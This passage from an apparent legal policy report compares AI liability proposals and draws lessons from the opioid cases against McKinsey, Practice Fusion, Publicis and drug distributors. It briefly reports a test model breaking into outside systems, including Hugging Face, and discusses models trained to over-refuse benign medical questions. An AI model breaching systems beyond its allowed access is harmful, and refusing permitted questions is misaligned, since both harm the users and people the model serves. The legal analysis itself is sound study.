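The Future of Life Institute sometimes favours shared liability. Its companion draft, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would make developers, hosts, integrators and deployers jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective frontier model, as long as their own conduct was a sufficiently direct cause. The 1,000 benefits claimants would get nothing under the catastrophe bill. They might get something under the companion bill, but only if the fault lay in the model rather than in how the integrator connected it to the case files. Neither draft would make a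 consultancy liable if it only gave advice.

### Porcaro's proposal

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, also begins with the example of dynamite. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wrote it after a model that OpenAI was testing with few safeguards broke into outside computer systems. There were at least four breaches, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the breach at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

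Porcaro suggests making a model's hosting provider and its user jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using it, without proof of carelessness. Judges and juries would then not have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required. He also thinks large financial penalties would do more for safety than voluntary meetings and would stop AI companies from leaving the public to bear their costs. He admits that courts might not accept the theory, since they have traditionally reserved this kind of liability for activities that threaten physical harm, and most of the harm he discusses is stolen data or lost money. State legislatures could extend it to cover those losses.

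These are better reasons for making somebody strictly liable than for choosing the host. OpenAI had both trained the model and was testing it, so the incident doesn't show what a separate cloud company should owe. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable for an abnormally dangerous activity. A host differs somewhat from a seller because the model keeps running on its machines, which it can switch off. But a cloud company that rents out machines without knowing what runs on them has much less control than someone setting off dynamite.

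The two proposals also treat open-weight models differently. Under the model bill, a developer that releases a frontier model's weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, whoever runs the model. Porcaro's rule would not cover that developer unless it also hosted or used the model.

In the benefits case, Porcaro's rule would apply to the agency as user and the cloud company as host. The agency may be immune from suits for damages, in which case the cloud company would owe the whole hospital bill. The integrator that never tested the agent would owe nothing under this rule, although someone might still sue it for negligence.

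### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the usual precedent for channelling liability to one party. In the 1950s reactor suppliers feared that a single accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires a plant's operator to hold insurance that also covers anyone else who is liable, such as the company that made a faulty valve. A victim can still sue the valve maker, but the operator's insurance pays. Many other countries go further and let victims sue only the operator.

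The Act originally capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. The limit is now about $16 billion, nearly all of which would come from the industry as a whole. Each operator carries $500 million of insurance for its own site, and after a large accident anywhere in the country, operators would have to contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor they run. In the most serious accidents, operators also give up the defence that they were careful.

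Victims get quick and fairly certain payment but give up any guaranteed compensation above the cap, although Congress has promised to consider further help. Suppliers lose most of the financial incentive to be careful that liability would give them, so the arrangement depends on safety regulators to make up for this. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil thinks that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate people. He wants liability to prevent AI catastrophes, and he doubts that regulators can write rules that keep frontier models safe, as they can for power plants.

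The model bill channels liability to the developer, but it has no cap, no compulsory insurance and no industry fund. A developer can therefore owe more than a nuclear operator would, while its victims may collect less. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a system closer to the nuclear one. Frontier AI companies would put their own money into a mutual insurer, which would enforce safety standards and have members review one another's incidents. Because members would help pay for one another's accidents, each would have a reason to care how the others test their models.

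### Contracts and insurance

The company that pays the victim will then try to recover the money from someone else. A cloud company's standard contract typically limits what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, and makes the customer cover claims that arise from its own use of the service. Developers often use similar terms. If an integrator pays a developer $500,000 a year and loses a $20 million negligence suit over harm that the model partly caused, such a limit leaves the integrator with at least $19.5 million to pay. Developers commonly promise to protect business customers against copyright claims, but these promises rarely cover injuries.

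The model bill would stop a developer from passing its own catastrophe liability to an integrator, but it seems to leave in place the limit on what the developer owes the integrator. An integrator that lost an ordinary negligence suit after a catastrophe could still recover little from the developer.

Insurers have been reducing their exposure too. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI, for policies that include professional liability cover. A consultancy or integrator would normally rely on that cover if a client sued over bad advice or faulty work. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies.

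Insurance exclusions make a company bear more of its own losses, which gives it a better reason to be careful, but they also leave less money for victims if it fails. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that Character.AI, the chatbot company in *Garcia*, had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026. A family with a new claim against it would probably have to wait for payment along with its other creditors.

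### A $10 billion accident

The difference between the proposals is clearest when the developer cannot pay in full. Suppose an agent built on a frontier model does $10 billion of property damage. The developer is worth $2 billion, the deployer is worth $1 billion, and the cloud company that hosts the model could pay the full amount. None is insured for the loss.

The accident had a 1% chance of happening in any year. The developer could have halved that chance by spending $15 million a year on extra safety testing. This would have reduced the expected harm by 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million a year, so the testing was well worth doing. The table compares what victims would collect with what the developer would save by testing. The last row shows an ordinary negligence rule, assuming the court treats the testing as reasonable care.

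| Rule | Who owes the $10 billion | Victims collect | Developer's yearly saving from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill | Developer | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Porcaro's rule, with the cloud company as host | Cloud company and deployer | $10 billion | Nothing directly |
| Porcaro's rule, with the developer hosting its own model | Developer and deployer | $3 billion | $10 million |
| Negligence | Developer, if it skipped the testing | $2 billion or nothing | $20 million |

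Under the model bill, victims recover only 20 percent of their losses unless they can also prove that an exempt company was negligent. The bill also gives the developer too little reason to test. Because the developer can lose only $2 billion, testing cuts its expected loss from $20 million a year to $10 million, which does not justify spending $15 million. This would be true even if the accident did $50 billion of damage.

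Under Porcaro's rule, victims recover everything if the cloud company counts as the host. If the cloud company gets $1 billion back from the deployer, it still loses $9 billion, and the testing would cut its expected loss from $90 million a year to $45 million. The cloud company cannot do the testing itself, but it can refuse to host the model until the developer does. But if it earns only $40 million a year from hosting, it is better off refusing even after the testing, because its expected loss is still $45 million a year, and society might lose a useful model.

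Porcaro does not say whether the developer or the cloud company is the host when a developer serves its own model from rented machines. In this example, the answer makes a $7 billion difference to the victims.

The negligence rule gives the developer the strongest direct reason to test, since careful testing would remove all its liability. But if the accident happens anyway, the victims get nothing from the developer. The incentive also disappears if there is an even chance that a jury would still find the developer careless after testing, because testing would then save it only $15 million a year, which is exactly what the testing costs.

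### How jurors divide the fault

Without joint and several liability, how much a victim collects depends on how a jury divides the fault. If the jury puts 80% on a user with no money, the victim may lose 80% of the compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on how people divide fault when generative AI is involved.

They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant judged two of four stories, which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants could first divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to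 divide the fault again. Finally, participants learned a legal rule for converting fault into payments and divided the fault once more, with a calculator showing how much each party would pay.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one, making 97 such judgments in all. When the AI was no longer an option, the deployer did not take on all of the AI's share in 71 of the 97 (73%). The rest of that share went to the user alone in 31 judgments, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17.

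The 73% figure depends on the debatable assumption that the deployer should take on all of the AI's fault. A participant might reasonably spread that fault among the other parties in proportion to the fault they already had. By that more lenient standard, participants still assigned too much fault to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

One participant originally assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After the AI was removed, the deployer's share fell to 30%, while the victim's rose to 25% and the user's to 45%. If the loss was $100,000, the user had no money and each party had to pay only its own share, the victim would collect $30,000 from the deployer. The victim would have collected $55,000 if the deployer had absorbed the AI's 15%. Under joint and several liability, the victim would collect $75,000 from the deployer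 even with the participant's final figures.

The last stage tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to help a victim once they knew that a small change in the fault percentages could greatly change the amount owed. They rarely did. Only 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%) crossed a threshold in the rule that participants had learned, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in a control group. One participant raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly the level needed to make it liable for the whole loss, and justified the change with an assumption that was not in the story.

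Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for deployers and users of generative AI who fail to take reasonable care, and cite the EU's Product Liability Directive as a precedent for sharing liability. Unlike Porcaro's rule, their proposal would protect a careful company. But a slightly careless deployer, with 1% of the fault, could owe nearly all the damages if the other defendants had no money. The proposal also wouldn't help victims when jurors assign them fault that belongs to the AI.

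The experiment is weaker evidence about intermediaries. Participants answered alone online, without hearing from lawyers or deliberating with other jurors, and none of the stories involved a separate cloud company, integrator or consultancy. The researchers treated the developer and deployer as one party because two corporations could divide liability between themselves by contract. The Future of Life Institute complains that smaller companies can't negotiate those contracts on equal terms.

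### Strict liability or negligence

Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but receive only part of the benefit. He gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask have good reasons, but a developer that has to pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm may train its model to refuse far too often.

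Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about integrators. Suppose a developer gives a university a copy of a model, and the university carelessly adapts it into a tool that misdiagnoses patients. He thinks the university may be liable, but that making the developer pay as well, when it had no reason to expect carelessness, would discourage it from sharing models for good purposes. Kahn mentions that strict liability could restrict open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets, side effects like those Goldman feared after *Garcia*.

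Weil answers that if AI is worth more than the harm it causes, customers will pay prices high enough to cover the liability, and that governments can separately subsidise benefits the market does not reward. Ramakrishnan doubts that a subsidy could be specific enough. It would have to reward a developer for answering particular questions well, because a general grant would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse them.

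Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about what negligence can cover. Weil thinks a court would ask only whether a developer had followed standard precautions, just as a court asks after a car accident whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Those precautions may be inadequate because nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe. Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to release a dangerous product can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

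The model bill largely avoids the objection about lost benefits, because it would not apply to ordinary harm from medical advice or a careless university. But it covers only catastrophes, where developers are least likely to be able to pay what strict liability requires. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways, one with a 1% risk of $1 trillion of damage and the other with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would take all its assets, so it will choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has some reason to choose the safer release, because that might persuade a jury that it was careful.

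Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses as a solution to insolvency. If an AI system did limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the company would pay for that risk as well as for the harm. He calculates that such damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times as large as a company could insure against if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times as large if there were ten. Judges may resist awards on this scale. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, although courts can consider the harm that might have happened.

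### Why liability may not be enough

Even supporters of negligence doubt that lawsuits alone can govern frontier AI. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that someone whose bank login was stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved. Judges sometimes limit liability because the total would be enormous, and cases can take years or decades to produce clear rules. The three would probably choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick one.

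In September 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in a newspaper article that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was better for the time being. He has since changed his mind, because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging. He also worries that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating the risks of their own models, as *Garcia* illustrated with Google's research. A developer that already faces a ruinous judgment may take bigger risks, hoping to earn enough to survive. Legislatures could reduce these problems by increasing damages when a developer had not hired independent evaluators, or by making its directors personally liable after a catastrophe. But he concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

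The Future of Life Institute does not rely on liability alone. Its *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before companies use or deploy powerful AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous systems.

### Bills in Congress and the states

Congress has not passed a law that divides liability between AI developers and deployers. The most direct attempt is the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025 that would let people sue developers in federal court under product liability principles. A deployer would be liable in the developer's place if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A deployer's liability could therefore depend on whether an integrator's work, such as connecting a model to the deployer's files, counts as a substantial modification.

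Two House proposals from 2026 deal mainly with catastrophic risk. *The Frontier Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives' text of 22 July, does not count harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. That could matter if an integrator's software was the real cause. *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026) describes a draft that two House members, one from each party, released in June. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The Future of Life Institute's bill would be an obvious target of that ban, because it declares development itself abnormally dangerous. A state law based on Porcaro's rule might survive, because the rule concerns hosting and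 use.

States are moving in different directions. A 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers in proportion to their responsibility when an automated decision leads to a discrimination claim. In Illinois, OpenAI has supported a bill to limit developers' liability, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The limit would apply to harm of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, provided the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. The Future of Life Institute would make developers strictly liable at close to the same levels of harm. If the developer in the $10 billion example qualified for the Illinois limit, its victims might not collect even the $2 billion.

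## What the opioid cases against consultants show about liability for advice

The Future of Life Institute's drafts leave out firms that only give advice, so anyone harmed by an AI system that a consultancy recommended would have to rely on existing law. In December 2024 the US Justice Department used existing law to charge the consultancy McKinsey over its advice on selling the painkiller OxyContin. McKinsey now helps companies put OpenAI's agents to work.

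### The plan to "turbocharge" sales

Purdue Pharma made OxyContin, an addictive opioid in slow-release tablets. McKinsey worked for Purdue on 75 projects between 2004 and 2019 and earned about $93.5 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Agreed Statement of Facts*, which McKinsey accepted as true.

In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to marketing OxyContin as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. Three executives, whose offices were near the conference room where McKinsey's consultants worked, also pleaded guilty. Purdue then spent more than five years under a corporate integrity agreement, a contract with federal health officials that restricted its marketing.

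In August 2010 Purdue switched to a tablet that was harder to crush or dissolve, and sales immediately began to fall. Purdue concluded that much of the drop came from people who had been abusing the drug. It kept a list, called Region Zero, of prescribers it suspected of supplying abusers or dealers, and its sales staff were not supposed to visit those prescribers. Their prescriptions fell by 86% after the switch.

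The integrity agreement expired in January 2013. In May, Purdue hired McKinsey to find quick ways of raising OxyContin revenue. McKinsey's plan, "Turbocharging the Sales Engine", had three main parts:

- **Choosing prescribers.** Sales staff would concentrate on "High Value Prescribers", the ones likely to write the most extra prescriptions after a visit. McKinsey picked the criteria, which included how much OxyContin a doctor already prescribed. Some of these doctors wrote 25 times as many prescriptions as their peers.
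- **Controlling the sales staff.** They would have less freedom to decide whom to visit. A consultant also suggested making it a permanent task to win back the "biggest losers", the prescribers whose numbers had fallen most.
- **Dealing with the pharmacies.** Under pressure from the Drug Enforcement Administration, a large chain had started to flag suspicious prescriptions, such as those for 120 or more tablets or those paid for in cash. McKinsey advised Purdue to raise this with the chain's senior managers and to explore posting the drug directly to patients. (A later McKinsey document suggested checking that those prescriptions were genuine.)

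McKinsey estimated the opportunity at more than $200 million in a single year. Purdue adopted several parts of the plan and paid McKinsey $7.45 million for the project. The sales visits slowed the decline in prescriptions and led to unsafe and medically unnecessary ones, many of which ended up with people who had no legitimate use for the drug.

### What McKinsey knew

The most damaging evidence is that McKinsey had already studied OxyContin abuse for the same client. In 2010 Purdue hired it to work out where abuse was happening and how to predict it. Purdue gave it the Region Zero list and its sales staff's reports on suspicious prescribers, which consultants called "a fascinating read". McKinsey judged the list incomplete and thought commercial data on each doctor's prescriptions was much more reliable. The lead consultant noticed that a few doctors wrote a large share of prescriptions,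 some of them "for unclear reasons".

Purdue shelved the study in March 2012. The following year McKinsey used the same commercial data to choose the doctors Purdue should visit.

McKinsey also had reason to know what kind of sales it was trying to recover. In September 2011 Purdue sent it a presentation showing that prescriptions had fallen fastest for high doses, for patients paying cash and for doctors already under suspicion. In 2013 a consultant who went on sales visits described a pharmacist who had a gun and was shaking, and added that abuse was "definitely a huge issue". Eight days before the August presentation, another consultant circulated a newspaper article about Purdue's database of suspect doctors.

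The evidence of what McKinsey knew is incomplete. The agreed statement acknowledges that Purdue's visiting lists included Region Zero doctors without McKinsey's knowledge. Yet in January 2014 a consultant told Purdue that its list still contained some of them. Perhaps McKinsey knew that these doctors were on the list but not who they were, in which case it would still have known that the plan was reaching suspected suppliers.

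McKinsey could also have argued that its work was innocent, but no jury weighed that argument against the emails. The drug was legal, the regulator had approved the new tablet, and some patients with severe pain were having trouble filling prescriptions.

In 2015 McKinsey designed FieldGuide, software to automate this kind of targeting, with Purdue as the first customer. In June 2016 a McKinsey presentation drew attention to a clinic where ten people had written almost 12,000 OxyContin prescriptions, more than twice as many as the 1,261 prescribers at a teaching hospital. Two months earlier, federal prosecutors had charged the clinic's owner with running a criminal conspiracy. This part of the story is the closest to AI, because software that targets the most promising customers will also target criminal ones if they buy the most.

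In 2017 McKinsey suggested that Purdue pay insurers a rebate, perhaps $7,000, for each patient who overdosed on OxyContin or became addicted to it. McKinsey presented the rebate as a way to give Purdue and insurers a shared interest in reducing addiction, and Purdue didn't adopt it. The proposal is weak evidence of what McKinsey knew in 2013, but it shows that a consultancy can estimate the injuries its client's product causes.

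### Work for the drug regulator

While advising Purdue, McKinsey worked for Purdue's regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). From 2014 to 2017, McKinsey assessed Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale, for about $5.1 million.

McKinsey had told the FDA that consultants who worked for the agency would typically stay off competitively sensitive projects for two years afterwards. A consultant who had helped lead the Sentinel work met Purdue's head of research in December 2015 and spent a day and a half in January 2018 advising Purdue on cutting costs. In 2016 another consultant suggested mentioning a colleague's Sentinel expertise in a sales pitch to Purdue. McKinsey admits that it did not tell the FDA about the overlap but denies that the Purdue projects were competitively sensitive.

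A similar conflict could easily arise with AI, since a consultancy might advise a government on AI rules and a company on complying with them.

### The December 2024 resolution

McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million over five years. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024) divides it as follows:

| Part | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $231.4 million | Two criminal charges |
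| Forfeiture | $93.5 million | Everything Purdue paid McKinsey from 2004 to 2019 |
| Virginia's Medicaid fraud unit | $2 million | Part of the criminal resolution |
| Civil settlement | $323.0 million | Claims under the False Claims Act |

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but suspend them as long as the defendant meets certain conditions. If McKinsey keeps to the terms for five years, prosecutors will ask the court to dismiss the charges permanently.

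The charge over the advice was a misdemeanour, conspiracy to aid and abet misbranding. The Department of Justice's charging document, the *Information*, sets out the unusual rule behind it. A pharmacy that fills an OxyContin prescription written for no legitimate medical purpose makes the drug "misbranded", which is a crime. McKinsey was several steps from that offence. A doctor wrote a prescription of this kind, a pharmacy filled it, Purdue's sales visits encouraged such prescriptions, and McKinsey agreed with Purdue on a plan for the visits.

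The more serious charge, a felony, was for destroying records. In July 2018 Martin Elling, a senior partner who had helped win the 2013 project, read that several states were suing a Purdue board member. He emailed a colleague to ask whether they should do anything other than "eliminating all our documents and emails". He then deleted Purdue files from his laptop. Elling pleaded guilty in January 2025, and in May a judge sentenced him to six months in prison, two years of supervised release with 1,000 hours of community service, and a $40,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Senior Partner at McKinsey & Company Sentenced*. Prosecutors did not charge anyone at McKinsey personally over the advice.

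The civil settlement resolved claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly causes a false bill to be sent to the government. Federal health programmes had paid for some of the unnecessary prescriptions. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* records the government's contention that McKinsey knowingly caused those bills by advising Purdue to step up its marketing. McKinsey admitted the underlying facts. The settlement also covers the conflict of interest at the FDA.

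Earlier settlements over the Purdue work had cost McKinsey $989.9 million, including $642.4 million for the 50 states, five territories and Washington, D.C. Mulvihill's *McKinsey agrees to $650 million settlement with feds over opioids work* gives a different breakdown of the earlier payments, with about $765 million going to state and local governments and $78 million to health funds and insurers.

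At a press conference transcribed in Rev's *Opioid Investigation Briefing*, US Attorney Christopher Kavanaugh stressed that McKinsey's $650 million federal settlement was more than 85 times what it had earned from the 2013 project. That comparison slightly overstates the penalty for the project, because the settlement also covers the deleted files, the FDA conflict and the fees from 74 other projects. It is about seven times the total fees Purdue paid McKinsey, and adding the earlier settlements brings the total to about $1.64 billion, or 17.5 times those fees. Even if the fees were all profit, a firm that foresaw payments of that size would have refused Purdue's business if it thought the chance of having to make them was more than about 6%. But the federal settlement came 11 years after the main advice, and some of the partners who shared the profits may have left by then.

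### Limits on McKinsey's later work

McKinsey may not do any work on the marketing, sale or distribution of controlled substances during the agreement's five-year term. Its managing partner must certify each year, under oath, that the firm has kept to the agreement and obeyed federal law. Before taking on any work, the firm must assess the client, its leaders, the country, the topic and the legal risks. Clients that recently faced a criminal case, or were recently under government supervision because of one, get a stricter review. Purdue would probably have received this stricter review in 2013, just after its integrity agreement expired.

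A separate five-year agreement with the health department's inspector general covers the quality of McKinsey's advice. An independent expert will review a sample of the firm's projects for health care and life sciences clients, including the advice it gave, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey*. A review of this kind might catch a harmful AI recommendation before a client adopts it. But the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2024) defines a project as work for a private client, so advice to a state benefits agency would apparently fall outside the review.

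It is hard to tell how much legal pressure changed McKinsey's behaviour. The firm stopped all opioid-specific work in 2019, the year it received its first opioid subpoena from the Justice Department. By then it had known about OxyContin's dangers for many years, which suggests that the threat of liability mattered more than knowledge of the harm. McKinsey (2024) says it should never have taken on the sales and marketing work.

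This kind of pressure can also lead people to write less down. In May 2017, while discussing sending slides to Purdue's executives, a McKinsey consultant warned a senior partner by text that the executives would have to testify, so it would be best to keep the firm's emails out of it. Elling's conviction may discourage people from deleting documents, but it gives them no reason to put things in writing.

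### Three other helpers

Practice Fusion sold software that doctors used to keep medical records. It asked for and received nearly $1 million from an opioid company to build an alert that prompted doctors to prescribe extended-release opioids, according to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020). The settlement called the opioid company "Pharma Co. X", but McKinsey's agreed statement names Purdue as the payer. McKinsey had advised Purdue in 2014 to advertise on records systems to reach doctors who refused sales visits. Nothing in the statement suggests that McKinsey proposed the payments to Practice Fusion.

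Practice Fusion paid $145 million in January 2020. It admitted taking kickbacks in the criminal part, worth more than $26 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. It admitted no liability in the civil settlements, worth the other $118.6 million, according to JD Supra's *Investigations Newsletter*. Bricker Graydon's *EHR vendor Practice Fusion agrees to $145 million settlement* reports that those settlements also covered alleged kickbacks for alerts in 13 other arrangements with drug companies. Healthcare Dive reported that an independent organisation now has to approve any sponsored alert.

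Of these cases, Practice Fusion's applies most readily to AI. The company never prescribed anything, and doctors could ignore its alert, but neither fact protected it. An integrator that took a drug company's money to make a hospital's AI assistant favour one painkiller would be in much the same position.

Publicis Health, part of a French advertising group, was Purdue's advertising agency for OxyContin. In February 2024 it agreed to pay $350 million to settle claims by state attorneys general across the country. The states said it had worked on Purdue's opioid marketing from 2010 to 2019 and had used recordings of doctors' conversations with patients to develop sales tactics. Publicis Health agreed to take no more opioid work, but it admitted no wrongdoing and described what it had done as standard advertising for a lawful product. This settlement is the weakest evidence of the three because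 Publicis Health accepted neither the states' account of the facts nor their legal theory.

The third case, *G.G. v. Salesforce*, led to a federal appeals court ruling. G.G. was 13 when she ran away from home, and a trafficker advertised her for sex on the website Backpage. She and her mother sued Salesforce, a business software company. They alleged that it had supplied Backpage with customer-management software, adapted the software to Backpage's needs and helped the site grow, although officials had publicly identified Backpage as a centre of sex trafficking.

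Congress has made helpers directly liable to victims of sex trafficking. A victim can sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they knew, or should have known, was engaged in trafficking. In August 2023 the federal appeals court in Chicago voted two to one to let G.G.'s case against Salesforce go ahead. It held that she did not have to show that Salesforce knew about her in particular, and that section 230 did not protect Salesforce because she was not suing it as a publisher. The court had to assume that her allegations were true, but its reading of the statute binds federal trial judges in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

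### What each case rested on

| Helper | Wrong by someone else | Sign of knowledge | What the help was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Purdue's part in the filling of prescriptions with no medical purpose | Its own study of abuse, emails and field visits | More sales to the heaviest prescribers |
| Practice Fusion | The drug company's illegal payments | It asked for the payments itself | Prompting doctors to prescribe opioids |
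| Publicis Health | Purdue's misleading marketing, as the states alleged | Years of work on opioids during the crisis | Promoting OxyContin |
| Salesforce | Sex trafficking through Backpage | Public warnings about Backpage | Helping Backpage grow |

In each case, the helper's liability first required a statute or an established offence. The knowledge required varied much more. The advice charge against McKinsey required knowing and intentional conduct, so prosecutors relied on internal documents. Salesforce could be liable for what it should have known, and public warnings were enough to meet that standard at an early stage of the case.

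The help also related to the harmful activity itself. This is doubtful in Salesforce's case, because customer-management software has many legitimate uses, but the court was persuaded by the long relationship and the allegation that trafficking was central to the client's business. A consultancy that had only redesigned Purdue's payroll would have faced much less risk of liability than McKinsey, even if it had known just as much about OxyContin.

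### When would AI advice meet these conditions?

Suppose the benefits agency's agent stops 5,000 payments a month. After complaints, the agency has caseworkers review each case first, and the number falls to 3,000. The agency's managers hire a consultancy to recover the lost savings.

The consultancy studies the 2,000 payments that the caseworkers saved and finds that 1,800 were valid. If the other 3,000 were all rightly stopped, there are 3,200 invalid claims a month. Unless the agent is missing some invalid claims, the agency can return to stopping 5,000 payments a month only by stopping at least 1,800 valid ones. If the consultancy still recommends the old target and suggests ending the caseworkers' reviews, it is close to McKinsey's position in 2013, because it has measured the harm and is now selling the same client a way to bring it back.

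The advice to remove the reviews matters as much as the 5,000 target, just as McKinsey's advice about pharmacies did. If the consultancy had recommended the target without studying the cases, it might have been careless, but no document would show that it knew. Advice to "use AI to check claims" would be even less likely to create liability. The consultancy would be more exposed if its fee were a share of the savings, as the cloud company would be if it charged for each stopped payment.

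AI may make this kind of knowledge harder to prove. McKinsey's consultants read the data and emailed each other about it. If an AI agent does the analysis and no consultant opens the file showing 1,800 valid claims, the firm can say that nobody there knew. But a court might still accept the file as evidence of negligence.

The hardest condition to meet is the underlying wrong. Stopping a valid payment by mistake is not a crime, and any benefits system will wrongly refuse some people. The claimants would have a stronger case if the agency had knowingly denied them their rights. Since 1970 the Supreme Court has required states to offer people a hearing before cutting off their welfare payments. Federal civil rights law lets a victim sue a private firm that conspires with state officials to violate the Constitution. The claimants could then pursue the consultancy even if the agency were immune,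 but they would have to prove that the two agreed to deny hearings, not just that they agreed on an ambitious savings target.

### The objections of consultancies

Consultancies can reply that none of this is settled law, because McKinsey never contested the charges and so no judge decided whether advice about sales visits can amount to conspiracy to aid misbranding. McKinsey also had strong reasons to settle that were unrelated to the merits. In the civil settlement, the inspector general's office promised not to use its discretionary power to exclude the firm from federal health programmes. Exclusion could harm a firm with many health care clients more than a fine would. McKinsey can still dispute the facts if a private victim sues it.

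McKinsey would also have had a better defence after the Supreme Court decided *Smith & Wesson* in June 2025. It could have argued that, like the gun makers, it wanted more sales and was indifferent to who bought the product. This argument seems less convincing for McKinsey, because the gun makers sold through distributors to every dealer on the same terms, while McKinsey chose the criteria for picking individual doctors and set out to recover sales that its client had partly attributed to abuse.

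The lack of precedent is therefore a good reason not to treat McKinsey's case as a rule for other advisers, but a weaker reason to ignore it. McKinsey stipulated to dozens of pages of facts, which ordinary settlements leave in dispute. Joshua Levy, the US Attorney for Massachusetts, told other professional firms to treat the compliance programme as a road map. Prosecutors can also bring similar charges without waiting for a court to approve the legal theory.

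A stronger objection is that ordinary advice does not assist any wrongdoing. Most AI failures come from poor testing or bad data, and most clients who ask a consultancy about AI want it to work. The opioid cases therefore offer little to people whom an AI system harms by accident. If prosecutors stretched the theory behind those cases to cover disappointing advice, consultancies might avoid the agencies with the worst error rates, which most need good advice.

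But when the government pays the bills, there is often a wrong for an adviser to assist. Suppose a consultancy tells a hospital group to use AI to find extra diagnoses in patients' notes, and the consultancy's own trial shows that the notes don't support a quarter of them. Each unsupported diagnosis that raises a Medicare payment could lead to a false claim. The consultancy could not safely avoid reading its trial results, because the False Claims Act defines knowledge to include reckless disregard of the truth. The benefits claimants could not use this law, because wrongly stopping their payments saves the government money.

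## What the opioid cases against drug distributors show about liability for supply

McKinsey helped Purdue choose which doctors to visit, while the wholesalers bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them to pharmacies. The wholesalers are a closer match for a cloud company because they supplied a huge number of customers and left decisions about individual patients to other people. Under *Taamneh*, a supplier like that normally has no duty to cut off customers who misuse what it sells. Federal law does impose that duty on drug wholesalers, and in 2021 three of them agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle claims that they had neglected it.

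### The duty to stop suspicious orders

The Controlled Substances Act puts oxycodone and hydrocodone in Schedule II, for drugs that have an accepted medical use but carry a high risk of abuse and severe dependence. These drugs may move only through a closed chain of manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors, as the Fourth Circuit explained in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation* (2025). Everyone in the chain must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and manufacturers and distributors may sell only to other registered businesses. The aim is to prevent "diversion", the transfer of lawful drugs to illegal use. The DEA doesn't have the staff to watch every registered business, so it relies on the businesses to police themselves.

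A distributor must check a pharmacy before taking it on as a customer. It must then run a system that identifies suspicious orders, and it must report those orders to the DEA. Under the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, an order is suspicious if it is unusually large or frequent, or far outside the normal pattern. In 2007 the DEA made clear that reporting a suspicious order and then shipping it anyway was not enough. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. later said that a distributor can either refuse to ship the order, or investigate it and ship only if the drugs are unlikely to reach the illegal market.

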